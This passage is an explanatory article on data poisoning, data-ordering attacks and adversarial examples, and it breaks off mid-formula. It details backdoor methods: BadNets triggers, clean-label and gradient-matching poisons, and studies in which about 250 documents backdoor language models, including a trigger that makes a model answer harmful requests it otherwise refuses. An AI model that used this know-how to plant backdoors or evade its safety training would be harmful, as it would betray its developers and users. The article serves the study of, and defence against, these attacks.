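# Data poisoning, data-ordering attacks and adversarial examples in deep learning

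## What are poisoning, data-ordering attacks and adversarial examples?

Data poisoning, data-ordering attacks and adversarial examples are ways of deliberately making a machine-learning system fail. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A data-ordering attack changes only the order in which training examples reach the model, or which examples reach it, without altering their content. An adversarial example is an input to a trained model, changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Researchers call this field adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field posted between 2021 and July 2024.

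Deep learning is vulnerable to these attacks because a deep network's behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules that someone wrote line by line. Training fits millions or billions of numbers to the examples, so anyone who can influence the examples can change how the network behaves. Even if nobody has tampered with the examples, the trained network can fail badly on inputs very close to ones it handles well.

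### A road-sign classifier and how to attack it

Suppose a carmaker trains a network to sort camera pictures into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Engineers collect several thousand labelled pictures. A program called the data loader fetches them from storage and feeds them to the training procedure in small groups. When training ends, the carmaker installs the network in cars, where it classifies pictures that nobody has labelled.

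A poisoner tampers with the training data, for example by adding pictures of stop signs that have a yellow sticker on them and are labelled "speed limit". A network trained on this data still classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it has learned to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a Post-it note. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. In text, a trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). Poisoning can also work without a backdoor, by making the network misclassify one particular sign or perform badly on all of them. In clean-label poisoning, every altered picture still has a label that looks correct to a person.

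A data-ordering attacker changes the order in which the model receives its training data and leaves the data itself unchanged. Malicious code in the data loader, or in the disk or operating system underneath it, sends genuine pictures in a chosen sequence, such as long runs of only stop signs. Someone who checks every picture in the dataset afterwards will find nothing wrong.

An adversarial example is used after training, and it works even on a network that honest people trained on clean data in random order. The attacker changes the picture, either by shifting its pixels a little or by sticking something on the real sign, until the network's classification changes.

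Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples can both use stickers, so they are easy to confuse. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can choose any sticker and trains the network to react to it. To make an adversarial example, the attacker has to search for a pattern that an untampered network already misclassifies. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model and describe a backdoor as something an attacker has introduced.

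### Loss, gradient and the SGD update

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Its adjustable numbers are its parameters, or weights, written together as $\theta$. For each picture, the sign network produces one raw score per class. A last step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the scores are 4 for stop, 2 for speed limit and 1 for warning, the probabilities are roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

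Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the picture shows a stop sign, the loss is $-\ln 0.84$, or about 0.17, and if it shows a speed-limit sign, the loss is about 2.17. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter a short way against its slope reduces the loss on that picture.

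Computing the gradient over the whole collection for every such move would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of $B$ examples instead. With $x_i$ for a picture and $y_i$ for its label, the loss on batch $k$ is the average

$$\hat L_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } k} L(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

and the update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \hat L_k(\theta_k).$$

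Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Gu and colleagues' American traffic sign dataset held 8,612 pictures, so an epoch over all of them in batches of 32 would take 270 updates. Training commonly runs for many epochs.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relies on the data loader drawing batches at random. The gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the gradient over the full dataset. A single batch's gradient can be far off, but the errors roughly cancel over many batches. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) based the attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* on the observation that training systems assume this randomness but rarely test or enforce it.

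Poisoning changes some of the $x_i$ and $y_i$ in these formulas. A data-ordering attack changes which examples go into batch $k$. An adversarial example leaves $\theta$ unchanged. To make one, the attacker typically takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture instead of the parameters, and changes the picture along that gradient to increase the loss.

### How a language model is made

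A language model is also a classifier of a kind. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers fit the model to a vast text collection by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the same cross-entropy loss, with the token that actually came next as the correct answer. No human labeller is involved. That has an awkward consequence for security: anyone whose web page gets into the collection has written both the example and its label. What comes out is a base model, fluent and widely informed, but with no particular tendency to follow instructions.

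The later stages together make up post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same loss on a much smaller, curated set of instructions and good responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage teaches little new raw capability and mostly shapes how the model responds. Preference optimisation uses comparisons in which one answer to a prompt is ranked above another. Developers can train a reward model on these comparisons and then optimise the language model against its scores, or they can train the language model on the pairs directly, a method known as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Preference datasets can be small. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which puts a poisoned model through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, used 9,369 pairs for DPO.

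In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes using software to compare mathematical answers with the known result and to run generated code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passes all of them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer such checks: a learned reward model adds noise that could overwhelm the training signal. The order of stages isn't fixed. The Apertus developers, for example, start reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, without a preference stage in between.

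Training in several stages gives an attacker more opportunities to interfere than training the sign classifier does. Pretraining text comes from all over the internet, demonstrations and comparisons come from smaller and usually better-guarded sets, and reinforcement learning depends on prompts and on whatever scores the outputs. Different organisations often run different stages, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model inherits whatever that model learned from its pretraining data.

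### Threat models

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. A rate of 95 per cent means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without a threat model is often unfalsifiable, meaning that no experiment could count against it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. How often a backdoor produces its chosen output and how often a patch on an object degrades performance measure different risks.

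Most of the attacker's possible aims fall under integrity or availability. An attack on integrity produces wrong answers that suit the attacker while the system keeps working normally for everyone else, as with the sticker on the stop sign. An attack on availability spoils the system for its legitimate users, for instance by corrupting the sign collection until the network is useless on any sign. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), makes this distinction, as does NIST. Both also list attacks on privacy, which extract information and are a separate subject. Shumailov and colleagues, however, classify a general loss of accuracy under integrity and use "availability" for the time and effort that training takes, so different papers would classify the same ruined model differently. An aim can also be broad or narrow. A malware author, for example, has the narrow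 aim of getting a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and does not benefit from the opposite mistake.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's internals, to black-box access, which at most lets the attacker send inputs and read the outputs. Many realistic cases lie between these extremes. An attacker without the internals can train a surrogate model to predict how the target will respond, and may label the surrogate's training data with the target's outputs. Biggio and Roli call the black-box extreme "zero knowledge", but point out that the attacker still knows something. For example, someone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

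Carlini and colleagues argue for testing defences against an attacker who knows everything, even though few real attackers do. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the mechanism and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. A defence therefore has to face adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that particular defence. A defence that survives white-box attackers will also survive black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. They also argue that testing against an attacker is useful even where no enemy exists, because it may reveal failures that random tests would probably miss. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the fault, whereas somebody trying to cause the failure may find it.

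What the attacker can change is a separate matter from what the attacker knows, a distinction that *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) draws carefully. Anyone may be able to download a public training set that hardly anyone can edit. For adversarial examples, researchers usually state the limit as a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. If $D(x, x')$ measures the difference between the original input and the altered one, the attacker looks for

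$$\max_{x' :\, D(x, x') \le \varepsilon} L(x', y; \theta),$$

the worst loss within the budget. When $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel and $\varepsilon$ is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, no pixel may move by more than eight steps. The share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget is the model's robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues admit that such budgets match real threats poorly, since nobody forces a vandal with a spray can to respect one. They defend them as well-defined, and because a model that fails under this narrow test will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

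A poisoning attacker is limited by how many examples they can insert or alter and whether they can change the labels. A data-ordering attack fits the capability that NIST's taxonomy calls source code control, one example of which is tampering with the random number generator.

| Attack | Access needed | Moment of attack | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A way to add or alter some training examples; for a backdoor, also a way to put the trigger into later inputs | Before or during training | Altered examples in the dataset, though clean-label ones look correct; with a backdoor, often almost no loss of ordinary accuracy |
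| Data-ordering attack | Control of the software or hardware that picks and delivers batches; no access to the model required | During training | Nothing in the dataset; a record of the delivery order would show it, and accuracy may drop |
| Adversarial example | A way to alter an input, plus the model's internals, its answers to queries or a surrogate | After training, at each use | Nothing in the dataset or the model; only the altered input, which can look identical to the original |

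### Where the attacks came from

The basic ideas are older than deep learning, and Biggio and Roli wrote their history partly to correct the belief that the field began with deep networks in 2014. By 2004 researchers had shown that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past simple filters, and in 2006 others poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used optimisation to calculate where a false training point would do the most harm to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. In their example runs, with 100 handwritten digits as training data, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find changes to inputs that would fool trained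 models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues got malicious PDF files past detectors in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fooled image classifiers, coined the term "adversarial examples", and found that a perturbation made for one network often fooled another trained on different pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes a perturbation in one step. BadNets demonstrated backdoors in deep networks in 2017. Data-ordering attacks came last, in 2021. Shumailov and colleagues write that until then researchers had commonly believed that poisoning a deep network required some malicious change to the data or the labels.

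## How does corrupted training data change what a classifier learns?

A poisoner may want to lower a network's overall accuracy, get one chosen photograph misclassified, or plant a backdoor that causes errors on photographs containing a trigger. A drop in overall accuracy is the easiest to notice, because anyone who tests the network will see it. An attacker who targets one photograph must choose it before training but never has to alter it. A backdoor also works on photographs taken after training, as long as the trigger appears in them.

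### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Whatever the aim, the poisoner chooses data and the defender's training turns that data into weights. Let $D$ be the clean training set, $P$ the poisoned examples, and $A$ a number that measures how well the trained network suits the attacker. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{P}\; A\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D \cup P} L(x, y; \theta).$$

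The second part is ordinary training on the mixed data, and the attacker chooses $P$ to maximise $A$ for the network that this training produces. The threat model limits $P$, for example to 1 per cent of the dataset with no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness steps. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy uses the loss on clean held-out examples as $A$, as *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) does. An attacker who wants one chosen picture to get a particular label uses minus the loss on that picture, computed with that label. For a backdoor, $A$ is high when the network gives the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger and the correct label to pictures without it.

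Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network. To judge a single candidate for $P$, the attacker has to train a whole network on it. Following a gradient would reduce the guesswork, but computing that gradient requires knowing how the trained weights would change if one pixel of one poisoned picture changed. For simple models with a single best solution, a formula gives the answer using a matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column per parameter. Muñoz-González and colleagues estimate that this takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$ for $p$ parameters. At a million parameters, which is small for a deep network, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and fills about four terabytes. The formula also holds only at an exact minimum, which deep network training seldom reaches. Finally, the attacker usually doesn't know the random starting weights or the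 batch order, both of which affect the final network.

Attackers therefore use approximations. Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced full training with a short run and traced a poisoned example's effect backwards through it, recomputing the earlier weights instead of storing them. *MetaPoison* (2020) estimated the effect over only a few training steps, and reported the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one MetaPoison attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, took as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training.

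### Wrong labels and overall accuracy

The crudest form of data poisoning puts the wrong label on a genuine picture. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) defines label flipping as an attack in which the attacker controls the labels of a fraction of the training points. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces experiments on label flipping back to 2011, when Biggio and others flipped labels in the training data of support vector machines, both at random and by careful choice. The carefully chosen flips succeeded even against training methods designed to resist bad data.

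The harm done by wrong labels depends heavily on whether they are random or chosen by an attacker. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and still got test accuracy above 90 per cent. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten, and the correct example brings the right digit to about eleven. With enough data, a classifier can learn from this small but consistent lead. The dataset had to be larger, though, because training still required many correct examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, describes deep networks as highly susceptible to flipped labels because they fit wrong labels along with right ones. The two findings are compatible because random errors are spread across the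 classes and largely cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every error favour the same wrong class. In the survey's example, a spam filter became much worse after someone relabelled a small fraction of the spam as legitimate.

Attackers can do even more damage if they can change the example as well as its label. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked a support vector machine with a single false digit. They copied a real digit, flipped its label and then optimised its pixels to do more harm, for instance by straightening the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1. The finished digit did far more harm than the flipped label alone. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to recognise all ten digits from 1,000 examples. Less than 6 per cent optimised poison almost doubled its error, while random label flips had a much smaller effect. When they aimed only to have 8s read as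 3s, less than 4 per cent poison raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent, with little effect on the other digits.

Neural networks at first seemed somewhat more resistant to poisoning than linear classifiers. On a spam dataset where the attacker controlled 15 per cent of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers reached 30 per cent and that of a tiny neural network reached 25 per cent. According to *MetaPoison*, results like these led Muñoz-González and colleagues to conclude that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learners. That conclusion did not hold up, at least for attacks that aim to cause only a single error.

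### Getting one chosen picture wrong

An attacker who controls the labels can easily cause a chosen picture to be misclassified. They add it to the training set with the wrong label, and a large network will memorise it. Clean-label poisoning is meant for the harder and more realistic case in which people check every label, so it uses pictures whose labels look correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker could leave such pictures on the web and wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up.

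Their method relies on the difference between what a person sees and what a network computes. Let $f(x)$ be the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, its internal summary of picture $x$. The attacker starts with a target $t$, say a photograph of the stop sign at a certain junction, and a base picture $b$ from the class they want it mistaken for, say a speed-limit sign. They then look for

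$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2.$$

The first term makes the network's internal representation of the poison nearly identical to that of the stop sign, which is called a feature collision. The second term keeps the poison looking like the speed-limit sign, so a reviewer correctly labels it "speed limit". A network that learns to label the poison "speed limit" then tends to give the stop sign the same label, because the two representations are similar.

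Shafahi and colleagues first attacked transfer learning, in which a developer takes a trained network and retrains only its last layer on a new task. The task was telling dogs from fish, with 900 training pictures of each. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different target picture each time, and one poisoned picture was always enough to make the network misclassify the target. Accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that this setting favored the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

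When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, a single poison failed. The early layers adjusted until the network again represented the poison like other pictures of its own class, while the target stayed with its own class. To keep the poisons and target together, they blended a copy of the target, at 30 per cent opacity, into 50 base pictures. This made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. They started from trained weights rather than from scratch, and continued training for ten epochs at a low learning rate.

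Geiping and colleagues got further in 2020 by giving up on collisions and imitating the gradient instead. Consider what would happen if the attacker could slip in the target $x_t$ with the false label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Training would take steps along the gradient of that example's loss. The attacker can't insert the example, but can adjust $n$ correctly labelled pictures by small perturbations $\Delta_i$ so that their combined gradient points the same way:

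$$\nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i; \theta).$$

Each SGD step that reduces the loss on the poisoned pictures then also moves the network towards the false answer on the target. Ideally the gradients would match at every $\theta$ that training passes through, but that is infeasible, so the attacker matches only their direction, not their length, at the weights of one trained surrogate model. Geiping and colleagues measured whether the alignment carries over to the victim's training run. They found that, on average, the poisoned network's updates kept pointing towards the false answer throughout training, whereas a clean network's updates came to point away from it.

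When 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images were poisoned by changing their pixels by at most 16 brightness steps, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, trained from scratch. The feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25 per cent of the time in the same setting. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time after changing 0.05 per cent of them by at most 8 brightness steps, and preparing the poison took under four hours on one graphics processor. These rates are rough because each experiment used only ten randomly drawn targets.

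The attack's success also depended on details of the victim's training. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 100 to 32.5 per cent if the victim randomly cropped and flipped its pictures, as most do, and the attacker hadn't planned for it. Planning for it brought the rate back to 91 per cent. On a harder benchmark, poison made with a ResNet-18 succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the same design and 8 per cent against an older one, VGG11. Making the poison with a mixture of designs raised success against VGG11 to 35 per cent. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model the attacker could not inspect, the false label was the top guess in one of five runs and among the top five guesses in all of them.

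### BadNets and the glasses

Backdoor experiments began by assuming a stronger attacker. In 2017 Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it if it scores well on private test data. The firm can poison the training data freely and even change the learning rate. Their first network classified MNIST digits, and one trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They copied some of the training pictures, brightened the pixel and changed the labels. They tested all 90 ways of changing one digit's label to another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.9 per cent of test images with the trigger, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

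They then poisoned the American traffic-sign data with three triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks classified between 90 and 94 per cent of marked stop signs as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. A backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network no longer gave one chosen wrong answer, but its accuracy on those signs was 74.9 per cent without the trigger and 61.6 per cent with it.

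*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a weak attacker, who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only slip in a few labelled pictures, as a dishonest employee might. The attacks were tested on a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding five noisy copies of one face, labelled with another person's name, made the network mistake that face for the other person's in all ten repetitions. A trigger that works on anybody's face required more pictures. After training with 57 pictures of various people wearing the same digitally added purple sunglasses, the network identified around 90 per cent of faces with those sunglasses as the target person, while other sunglasses had no effect.

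The often-quoted figure of about 50 poisoned samples comes from this experiment, but the number needed depends a good deal on the trigger. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses in the poisoned pictures faint enough to escape notice, 57 samples still worked for the purple sunglasses, but the success rate for a large pair with thin black frames was only 7.25 per cent. With 577 samples, every pattern they tried passed 90 per cent. When real people wore real glasses, 40 samples were enough for two of the five volunteers, but even 200 did not bring the success rate to 100 per cent for the other three.

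### A toy backdoor

Fifty-odd pictures among 600,000 seem too few to matter. A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes it clear why they can. Take a logistic classifier that decides between "speed limit" ($y=1$) and "stop" ($y=0$). It computes a score

$$s = w \cdot x + b + v\,t,$$

where $x$ holds the ordinary features, $t$ is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if not, and $v$ is the weight on the sticker. The probability of "speed limit" is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so the classifier changes its answer when the score passes zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $v$ is

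$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (\sigma(s) - y)\,t.$$

Every clean example has $t = 0$, so this gradient is zero and no amount of clean data changes $v$.

Now add stop signs that carry the sticker and the label "speed limit". Suppose that their ordinary features give a score of $-5$, which means the classifier is over 99 per cent sure they are stop signs, and that $v$ starts at zero. With learning rate 0.1 and batches of one, each poisoned example changes the weight by

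$$v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(1 - \sigma(s)).$$

The first adds 0.099. As the score climbs the steps get shorter, and near zero each adds only 0.05. Treating the climb as continuous gives the number of poisoned updates needed to reach zero:

$$\int_{-5}^{0} \frac{1 + e^{s}}{0.1}\, ds = 10\,(6 - e^{-5}) \approx 60.$$

After about 60 poisoned updates, the classifier gives a stop sign with a sticker about a 50 per cent chance of having the wrong label, and the next few updates make it misclassify the sign. The total is the same whether a thousand or a billion clean examples come in between. Six poisoned pictures, each seen once in each of ten epochs, would supply the 60 updates. Raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label from 50 to 95 per cent takes roughly another 210 updates, because an example that the classifier already gets right produces little gradient. *When Stronger Triggers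 Backfire* (2026) derives a related effect for logistic regression. Making the trigger stronger in the training data helps the attacker only up to a point, after which the poisoned examples become so easy to fit that the classifier relies less on the trigger.

This result assumes that the sticker feature is exactly zero in all clean data, that the other weights stay fixed, and that each batch contains one example. In real training, poisoned examples also push the ordinary weights towards "speed limit", and clean examples push them back. In a batch of 32, the poisoned example's gradient is divided by 32, so at the same learning rate the attack takes about 1,900 appearances. A larger trigger can reduce the number needed. If $t$ were 8 instead of 1, a single update would raise the score by 6.4, so one poisoned example would be enough.

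Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved a general version of this last point. If clean data never vary along some direction, a single large enough training example along it is certain to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier, and the poisoned classifier treats clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would. If clean data do vary along that direction, the example has to outweigh them, and the size that guarantees success grows with the number of clean examples. On standard datasets, examples much smaller than the guaranteed size also worked. The researchers did not test whether a simple filter would catch such a large example, though it plausibly would.

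Weight decay removes the toy's indifference to clean data. This common training technique shrinks every weight slightly at every update, including the clean ones:

$$v \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,v - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, a weight loses one part in 100,000 per update. The score is zero when $v$ is 5, and at that value decay removes 0.00005 per update while a poisoned example adds 0.05. The two balance when one update in 1,000 is poisoned. If poison is rarer than that, $v$ settles below 5 and the sticker never changes the answer, no matter how long training runs. Decay also weakens a backdoor after the poison stops. A weight of 8, enough for 95 per cent confidence, falls back to 5 after about 47,000 clean updates. So the number of poisoned examples alone determines whether the backdoor works only if nothing shrinks the trigger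 weight. Otherwise, their share of the data matters as well. Experiments are needed to show whether the number or the share matters for language models.

A deep network has no separate weight for a sticker. Even Gu and colleagues' corner pixel, which is dark in every clean digit, feeds into filters that the network also applies to the rest of the image, so clean examples still produce some gradient for the weights in those filters. However, the neurons they found that fired only for the trigger are close to $v$ in the toy example, because clean images barely activate them.

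### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Developers usually check a network on held-out pictures drawn from the same source as the clean training data. This test cannot detect the backdoor in the toy classifier, because every test picture has $t = 0$. That multiplies $v$ by zero, so every score is the same whether $v$ is 0 or 8.

Real networks come close to this. With five poisoned pictures, the face recogniser's clean accuracy ranged from 97.50 to 97.85 per cent over ten repetitions, against 97.83 per cent for an unpoisoned network. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks averaged between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent on clean signs, against 90.0 per cent for the unpoisoned one. The average can hide a larger drop in one class. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. A careful customer might have noticed that drop, but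 would have been unlikely to infer from it that a bomb sticker was the trigger.

A larger test set helps very little, because random tests seldom expose a rare fault. If one picture among 10,000 did expose it, measured accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A larger test set also helps very little against an attack on a single chosen photograph, because that photograph is very unlikely to be in the set. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it in the training data or inside the network.

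## How much poisoned text does it take to corrupt a language model?

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of it. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and others set the share at 0.1 per cent and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and a common benchmark, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is 20 tokens per parameter. If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the data, the attacker has to write more poison for a larger model, which makes the largest models the safest. Size offers no protection if the attack needs a fixed number of documents. The toy classifier could need either a fixed percentage or a fixed number, depending on whether anything shrinks its trigger weight between poisoned updates.

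### 250 documents at four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of every size on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

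Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, which researchers call a denial-of-service backdoor. Its practical advantage is that researchers can measure it right after pretraining. They can't measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests until the model has been trained to refuse them.

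To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. If a model gives equal probability to 50 tokens at every step, its perplexity is 50. Each model continued 300 test excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because the text was then visibly degraded.

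The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. With 250, the average rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, that is 0.00016 per cent of the training data, or one token in about 620,000. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the same data would take about 155,000 such documents.

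| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The number of poisoned documents needed is only "near-constant" across model sizes. The training curves in Anthropic's summary of the study show that, with 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model acquired the backdoor last, about three-quarters of the way through training. Its perplexity rose by about 240, while the other models' had risen by roughly 400 to 500 by the end of training. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes overlap. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began to change after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with only 100 may have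 had slightly too few to implant the backdoor.

In the main comparison, larger models also train on more clean text. They might learn more from each poisoned document, which could hide any dilution by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data give better evidence about dilution because they vary the clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. For the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the data was halved, unchanged or doubled. Dilution therefore seems weak, at least over that fourfold range.

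### A second behaviour, and poison packed into batches

Gibberish may be unusually easy to teach, since the model only has to stop producing sensible text. Souly and colleagues therefore also tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computation, they continued training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate states. Each poisoned sequence contained the trigger at a random position, followed by 300 tokens of German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had been trained on.

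They also took the model as it was after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training, and trained each version on a few entirely poisoned batches. With the same learning rate, all three reached a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Four of these batches hold 4,096 sequences, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that the poison was packed together. When the researchers poisoned 10, 25 or 50 per cent of a batch, it took more poisoned sequences to achieve the same success with the denser batches. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that contain poison. This is plausible because SGD averages over the batch, so a hundred poisoned sequences in one batch still produce only one update. If a real attacker scattered a few hundred documents at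 random through a web-sized corpus, they would rarely share a batch. Nearly every one would contribute to a different update, so packing would be less of a problem for the attacker than for the experimenter.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions that came with a trigger and refuse them otherwise. They mixed these examples with harmless instructions and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This hundredfold increase had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model fine-tuned through the company's public service. The German backdoor needed between 50 and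 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

For Llama, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

Holding the success rate fixed and solving for $\beta$ gives

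$$\beta = c + 6.6\,\ln\ln n,$$

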